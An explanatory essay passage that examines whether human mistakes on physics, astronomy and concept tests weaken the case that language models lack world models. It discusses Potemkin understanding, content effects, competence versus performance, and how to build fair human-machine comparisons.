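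The comparison isn't quite fair, because the groups were scored differently. A drawing was wrong if the path curved, while a reach was right if the student's knuckle came within an inch of the ball's true path. The students who reached also saw the ball moving, which the others did not. And people sometimes make the error even when they act. In another experiment from 1983, people had to push a puck so that it would slide through a curved channel without touching the sides, and 25% tried to give it a curving motion.

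People may not need a model of the relevant physics to act successfully, either. A baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that it seems to move in a straight line at a constant speed. This brings him to the right place without predicting where the ball will land. Jennings and Davies cite an experiment in which players caught virtual balls whose paths broke the laws of physics. That would be very hard to explain if the players relied on predicting real trajectories.

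The rider's skill shows that she knows how a bicycle responds to her body, but not that she has a hidden model of the chain. She only needs to know that pushing the pedals moves her forward. Lawson's test was therefore accurate about what riders know of the chain, and would be misleading only if someone took it as a test of everything they know about bicycles.

### Language models on mechanics tests

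Language models explain bicycles and curved tubes well, so a verbal test could make them look better at mechanics than they are. The Force Concept Inventory, the basic physics test whose wrong options come from students' own mistakes, is a good example, because one of its 30 questions is about a ball leaving a curved channel.

In 1998, the physicist Richard Hake compared 62 courses with about 6,500 students who had taken the inventory or a similar test before and after. He measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

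g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

The average was 0.23 in traditional courses and 0.48 in courses where students discussed and worked through problems in class. A class that started at 45% would finish at about 58% after a traditional course and 71% after an interactive one.

*Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) reviews models' results on the inventory. ChatGPT-3.5 performed about as well as a typical university student after one semester of physics, and ChatGPT-4 came close to expert level. GPT-4V, which could also read images, did well overall but had trouble with questions that required interpreting a figure.

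*Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) gave GPT-4o many such tests as images of the printed pages a student would see. In every subject except laboratory skills, it did better than the average student who had taken a course. It did worse on questions that depended on a picture than on questions in words alone.

These models are now old. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) compared three generations of models on university subjects instead of the inventory. Even the first generation scored above 85% in classical mechanics, and the newest models had higher and more consistent scores overall. Current models probably make few mistakes on the inventory's text questions. They may still make more on questions with pictures, since errors in visual perception caused most of the wrong answers in Google's Humanity's First Exam.

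A high score is also weaker evidence of a world model in a language model than in a student. Teachers and researchers have written about the inventory for more than 30 years, and *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) counts 33 shared translations. A model could have learned the answers physicists prefer from this text, including the straight path for the ball, without being able to work out what a ball would do in a new situation.

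There is some evidence that language models can explain things they can't do. ChatGPT broke a chess rule that it had just explained, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 recognized grids that they couldn't reliably navigate. These examples resemble the reverse of the rider's case, in which a person can ride a bicycle but can't explain how. Neither example concerns mechanics, however, and companies have since replaced the models involved.

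People sometimes fail in this direction too. Lawson, who is also a scuba diver, once jumped into a harbour carrying three people's lead weight belts and sank to the bottom. She knew her own belt was weighted so that she would only just float, and afterwards she could easily explain what had gone wrong. She dropped the two extra belts and managed to reach the ladder.

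## What human error shows about language models

Nobody would conclude from Lawson's jump into the harbour that she had no idea how lead behaves in water. The argument from human error is that a language model's mistakes likewise don't prove that it lacks a world model. The strength of this argument depends on which people's mistakes are used for comparison and what those people knew.

### The argument in five steps

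Alexander relied on this argument when he compared GPT-3 with a five-year-old, but he didn't set it out formally. A full version looks like this:

1. Many people give wrong answers to simple questions about some part of the world.
2. At least some of these people have a world model of that part of the world.
3. So a system can have a world model of something and still get simple questions about it wrong.
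4. So a language model's wrong answers don't prove that it has no world model.
5. So language models probably have world models, as people do.

The surveys of astronomy and Lawson's bicycle drawings support the first step well, even though some of the wrong answers were guesses.

Most versions of the argument go wrong at the second step. Someone who says the Sun goes around the Earth certainly has a model of his own kitchen but may have no model of the solar system. Many of the people who ran a bicycle chain around both wheels probably had no model of the chain. A critic like Marcus would therefore predict these mistakes.

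The argument depends on examples of people who have the relevant model and still make mistakes. The people in San Diego who pointed the wrong way to Reno are a good example. The astronomers who did badly on children's questions about the Earth are a better one, although ambiguous wording caused many of their errors.

A single person like this is enough to establish the third step, and the fourth follows from it. That refutes anyone who claims that no system with a world model would make such mistakes. It is less damaging to someone who claims only that mistakes make a world model less likely, which is closer to what Marcus said when Alexander pressed him. How much less likely depends on how often each kind of system fails. By Bayes' rule,

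odds against a world model after a failure = odds before × P(failure | no world model) / P(failure | world model)

Suppose a system is equally likely to have a world model or not, and systems without one fail a certain question 60% of the time. If systems with a world model fail it only 5% of the time, one failure makes the odds 12 to 1 against a world model. If they fail it 40% of the time, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. Evidence of human error raises the estimate of how often systems with a world model fail, so it makes a wrong answer less informative but not worthless. Further failures add evidence, but failures on ten rewordings of one question add little if the same confusion causes them all.

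This calculation also assumes that a language model with a world model would fail about as often as a person with one. Nobody knows whether that is true, because testing it would require counting the mistakes of language models that have world models, and researchers can't yet identify such models for certain.

The fifth step doesn't follow, because a coin has no world model and also fails tests that people fail. Evidence that a language model has a world model has to come from somewhere else, such as the experiments that edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

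### If people don't have tidy models either

Someone could accept all the evidence of human error and conclude instead that people who fail these questions also lack world models. This is reasonable for the solar system, since many adults may know little more than a sentence about the Earth and the Sun. It is much less reasonable for geography, because it would imply that the people in San Diego have no map of the United States in their heads, even though they could tell you that Nevada is next to California.

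More plausibly, people have partial models that work for some questions and not others. This was roughly Alexander's view, and diSessa's work on physics supports it. If this is right, a critic can't require a machine to have a complete and consistent model without requiring the same of people.

Marcus could accept most of this, because he requires a world model to be stable but not complete. Instability is a more serious problem for defenders of language models than ignorance, since a system that states a fact and then contradicts it is very different from a person who never learned the fact. Ignorance is also a poor excuse for a chatbot, because its training text contains most elementary facts many times.

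### Potemkin understanding

The best-known attempt to measure this kind of contradiction is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025). They named the problem after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognized that the lines didn't rhyme.

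Their argument starts with why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F,

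f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. A language model has Potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but its interpretation differs from f\*.

The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly:

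| Task | Published Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the first rate so that guessing would score 1, which makes it about twice the share of wrong answers. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, says this inflates the numbers. The post's corrected table halves all three rates, but the researchers had doubled only the first.

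The post's main criticism is much better. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, and students can memorize a definition without being able to use it. The framework defines a keystone in a way that rules out Potemkin understanding in people, so its absence in people is an assumption, not a finding.

Some of the tasks would be hard even for someone who understood the concept. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To show it could use this idea, a model had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. An economist would want to work this out on paper. Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in game theory but only 17% of those in literature, so task difficulty seems to matter a lot.

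The framework also makes no allowance for slips, because it treats every answer as part of the model's interpretation. An economist who understood Pareto optimality but miscounted once would count as having the wrong concept. Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a definition alone was too easy a keystone, and also required some correct classifications, but this helped only modestly. However, they credited a model with understanding only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A system that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row right only about 35% of the time.

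A second experiment avoids some of these problems. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time, which is hard to dismiss as a few slips. The rate was only about 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, and DeepSeek's reasoning model also contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek's ordinary model. This suggests that much of the incoherence came from answering without enough reasoning first.

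In a third test, the models wrote questions and answers, sometimes adding a subtle error on purpose, and then graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. That claim is too strong, because people can overlook subtle errors in answers about things they understand.

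All these models are now old, but newer research has found similar weaknesses. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models detect when a software term appears in the wrong context but can't reliably judge definitions, and sometimes reject correct ones. The paper attributes this to next-token prediction, an explanation developed after its original predictions had failed.

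In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) offer a different explanation of such results. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for each other. Some jurors reason well and others badly, but the jury must give one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each word a model writes. The mechanisms that produce a good definition may not be the ones that produce a good example, and a worse mechanism can override a sound one.

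On this view, a bad example after a good definition shows that success at explaining is a poor guide to success at doing, not that the definition gave only the appearance of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann consider the objection that human minds are divided too. They reply that in people the two abilities go together often enough for one to be a useful sign of the other. That is probably true of haiku, but Lawson's cyclists show that one can be a very poor sign of the other.

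The Potemkin results therefore count against part of the argument from human error. A survey respondent who never learned about the Earth's orbit isn't a good comparison for GPT-4o contradicting itself about a rhyme. But without human scores, the results can't show that people never contradict themselves in this way. A system that contradicts itself could also have a partial world model that it doesn't always use.

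### Mistakes that depend on knowing something

Some mistakes that people and language models share are signs of knowledge. For example, people often reject arguments like "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" because they know the conclusion is false, even though it follows from the premises.

Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured this effect in 1983. People accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. They also accepted valid arguments more often when the conclusion was believable (89% versus 56%). Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter changes people's answers even when the logic is the same.

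In 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported content effects in several large language models. Like people, the models reasoned more accurately when the logical answer agreed with what is true of the world than when the two conflicted.

A system with no information about penguins couldn't make the mistake for this reason. So this kind of error is weak evidence that a model has relevant information about the world and has difficulty setting it aside. It is much weaker evidence of a world model, since a strong association between "penguins" and "can't fly" could produce the same error. The models may also have picked up this pattern from their training text, which was written by people who reason this way.

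Luria's peasants may have shown an extreme form of the same effect when they answered from what they knew instead of from his premises.

### Competence and performance

If a system can know something and still fail a test of it, researchers need a way to tell whether it failed for lack of knowledge or for some other reason. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from developmental psychology the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. Poor memory or clumsy hands, for example, can keep someone from showing what they know.

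Babies, for example, apparently expect things to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they didn't. In psychologists' experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float in the air than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar. Since he failed even when he didn't need to speak, Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

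Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine people's limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. He used the second in a 2019 study with Zhenglong Zhou. Image classifiers sometimes label what looks like visual noise as an armadillo. This could mean that they see nothing like people do, or it could reflect the task, since a classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list while a person can call the image noise. Zhou and Firestone showed people such images with a few possible labels, and people usually guessed correctly which one the machine had chosen.

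Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models and identify three things that can hide a model's abilities. A test may require an unrelated skill, as when researchers ask a small model which of two sentences is better English instead of comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. The model may not be able to do enough computation before it answers, which is why writing out intermediate steps often helps. Or one mechanism may interfere with another, as when a network has learned a general method of addition but still relies partly on memorized sums.

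They use nested sentences, such as "The dogs that the girl near the trees feeds are asleep," to show how much unequal conditions can matter. To choose "are" over "is", a reader has to connect the verb with "dogs" and ignore "girl", which is closer. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did.

But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no explanation of the task. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen gave large models a prompt with a few examples to make up for this difference. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than people had faced. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

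The original comparison had therefore measured differences in preparation as well as in grammatical ability, and a fairer test didn't support the conclusion that people could do something the models couldn't. Lampinen's result doesn't show that people and models process the sentences in the same way, however, and examples can teach a shortcut, as they did for the smaller models on the grids of fruit.

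This approach is risky because a determined defender can blame any failure on performance. Nim's case suggests that someone who blames a particular obstacle should remove it and test again. Longer reasoning eliminated most of GPT-5's illegal chess moves, which supports the claim that it had been able to do better. If a failure persists after every reasonable change of this kind, a lack of competence becomes the better explanation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that the distinction "cuts both ways", because a high score can overstate what a model can do, just as a low one can understate it.

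### The idealized human

Critics can also misjudge the human side of the comparison. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) accuses them of "anthropofabulation", or judging machines against an exaggerated view of what people can do. He is responding in part to an earlier review by Marcus.

One of Buckner's examples is the amount of data machines need. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Critics add that people can learn a new written character from a single example. Buckner replies that people get far more training than most people assume. Someone who learns a character from one example has already spent years looking at shapes and writing by hand.

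Buckner deliberately left language out of his article, along with the question of whether neural networks can learn causes. So he didn't defend GPT-3 against the charge that it lacks a world model, though he thought the same bias affects judgments about language.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, provide evidence that it does. They took 30 questions from each of nine AI tests of social, moral and commonsense reasoning and gave them to 117 people. On average, the people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one test, about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

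A researcher who assumed that people score close to 100% on these tests would therefore treat a model's 75% as a serious failure. But many of the questions are about irony or morality, and their official answers may be wrong or a matter of opinion. The result is weak evidence of how people would do on Marcus's question about the dining table and the door.

The opposite mistake is to choose weak human competitors. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, gives the example of a study that compared ChatGPT with doctors who answered medical questions on Reddit. Evaluators rated 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Doctors may put less effort into answering strangers on a forum than into answering their patients.

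### Which people, and whose mind

Human scores can differ widely depending on whether they measure an average adult, an expert or the best person on each question. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The average score was about 64% on the harder of its two sets, but for 790 of the 800 puzzles across both sets, at least one person found the answer. The paper warns that its averages describe online workers paid at a certain rate, not human ability in general.

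Which people a model should be compared with depends on the claim. The average human score helps decide whether a chatbot gives better answers than the person who would otherwise do the job. The best human answer to each puzzle shows that people can solve it, but it may come from a different person each time, so the combined score may not belong to any one person. For the argument from human error, the most useful people are those who certainly have the relevant world model, so the astronomers matter more than the survey sample.

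Even a representative average is weak evidence of how any one person thinks. Suppose a group answers ten questions about the solar system and 70% get each one right. Seven in ten people might know all ten answers and the rest none, or each person might know seven, with the errors spread evenly over the questions. The published percentages would be identical, although the first group contains people with a good model and people with none, while everyone in the second has patchy knowledge.

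*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measured how well a group's average predicts an individual's answers. It compared the answers of each of 1,567 participants in a large set of experiments with the average answers of everyone else. The correlation averaged 0.415, where 1 would be perfect, so most of the variation in a person's answers remained unexplained. The correlation for a language model's predictions was lower, at 0.350. These weren't tests of factual knowledge, but the group figures for astronomy may also be a poor guide to any one person's answers.

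This is a serious problem for comparisons with a chatbot. A model that answers a question correctly in 72 of 100 attempts is inconsistent, but if 72 of 100 people answer it correctly, each person may still be consistent. Repeated runs of one model also aren't equivalent to a sample of people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to 37 models and found that their answers varied too little, resembled each other too much and were more coherent than people's.

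### A fair test of the Sun and the Earth

Ying and colleagues make their recommendations for tests of whether AI is human-like, meaning that it has the same patterns of answers and mistakes as people. They distinguish this from being human-level, which requires only an equal score. Having a world model is different from both. A chess engine has an explicit model of the board, but it plays far better than people and makes different mistakes.

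Their advice is still useful for comparing people's world models with those of machines. Combined with Firestone's, it suggests these conditions for a fair comparison:

- Give the questions to real people, in large enough numbers to get a reliable result.
- Choose people who suit the claim, and report who they were.
- Give people and models equivalent instructions, practice, time and ways of answering.
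- Compare the pattern of mistakes as well as the totals, and keep each person's answers together.
- Decide beforehand what the world model should enable someone to do, and test that.

The usual comparison on the Sun and the Earth meets few of these conditions. The survey uses a large sample of real people, but interviewers asked them the question without warning, whereas a chatbot's training text usually contains the answer many times. The percentage of right answers also doesn't show what any of the people could do with the fact.

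A fairer version would give each person and each model the same linked questions, with the same chance to think and to say "I don't know". It would repeat the questions in different words to check for consistency, and include one that is hard to answer by reciting a fact. For example, if the Earth kept spinning as it does now but orbited the Sun in the opposite direction, would the time from one noon to the next be longer or shorter?

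The solar day, from one noon to the next, would be shorter if the Earth orbited the Sun in the opposite direction but kept spinning the same way. The Earth takes about 23 hours and 56 minutes to turn once relative to the stars. By then it has moved along its orbit, so it needs another four minutes to bring the Sun back overhead. With the orbit reversed, it would need about four minutes less than the time for a full turn, so the solar day would last about 23 hours and 52 minutes. Working this out requires combining two motions and changing one of them, which takes more than a map on the scale Mitchell borrowed from Andreas.

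| Possible result | What it would show | What it wouldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 28% of a survey sample don't say that the Earth goes around the Sun | Ordinary adults can fail this question | That people with a model of the solar system fail it |
| A language model always answers the survey question correctly | It has the fact and can reliably produce it | That it can use the fact |
| The model sometimes gives the wrong answer | It is unreliable on this question | That it has no model of the solar system |
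| The model is right about the orbit but wrong about noon | It didn't work out this consequence under these conditions | That it differs from most adults |
| The model is right about noon and many similar changes | It behaves as if it has a world model of these motions | Where the world model is inside the network, or whether it works like a person's |

Most adults would probably get the question about noon wrong or guess, so their failures would do little to explain the language model's. Astronomers would be a better comparison. If they also failed, the question would be too confusing to test whether anyone has a model of the solar system. If they passed and the language model kept failing with the same time and instructions, its failure would be good evidence that it lacks a model they have, even if the general public also got the question wrong.
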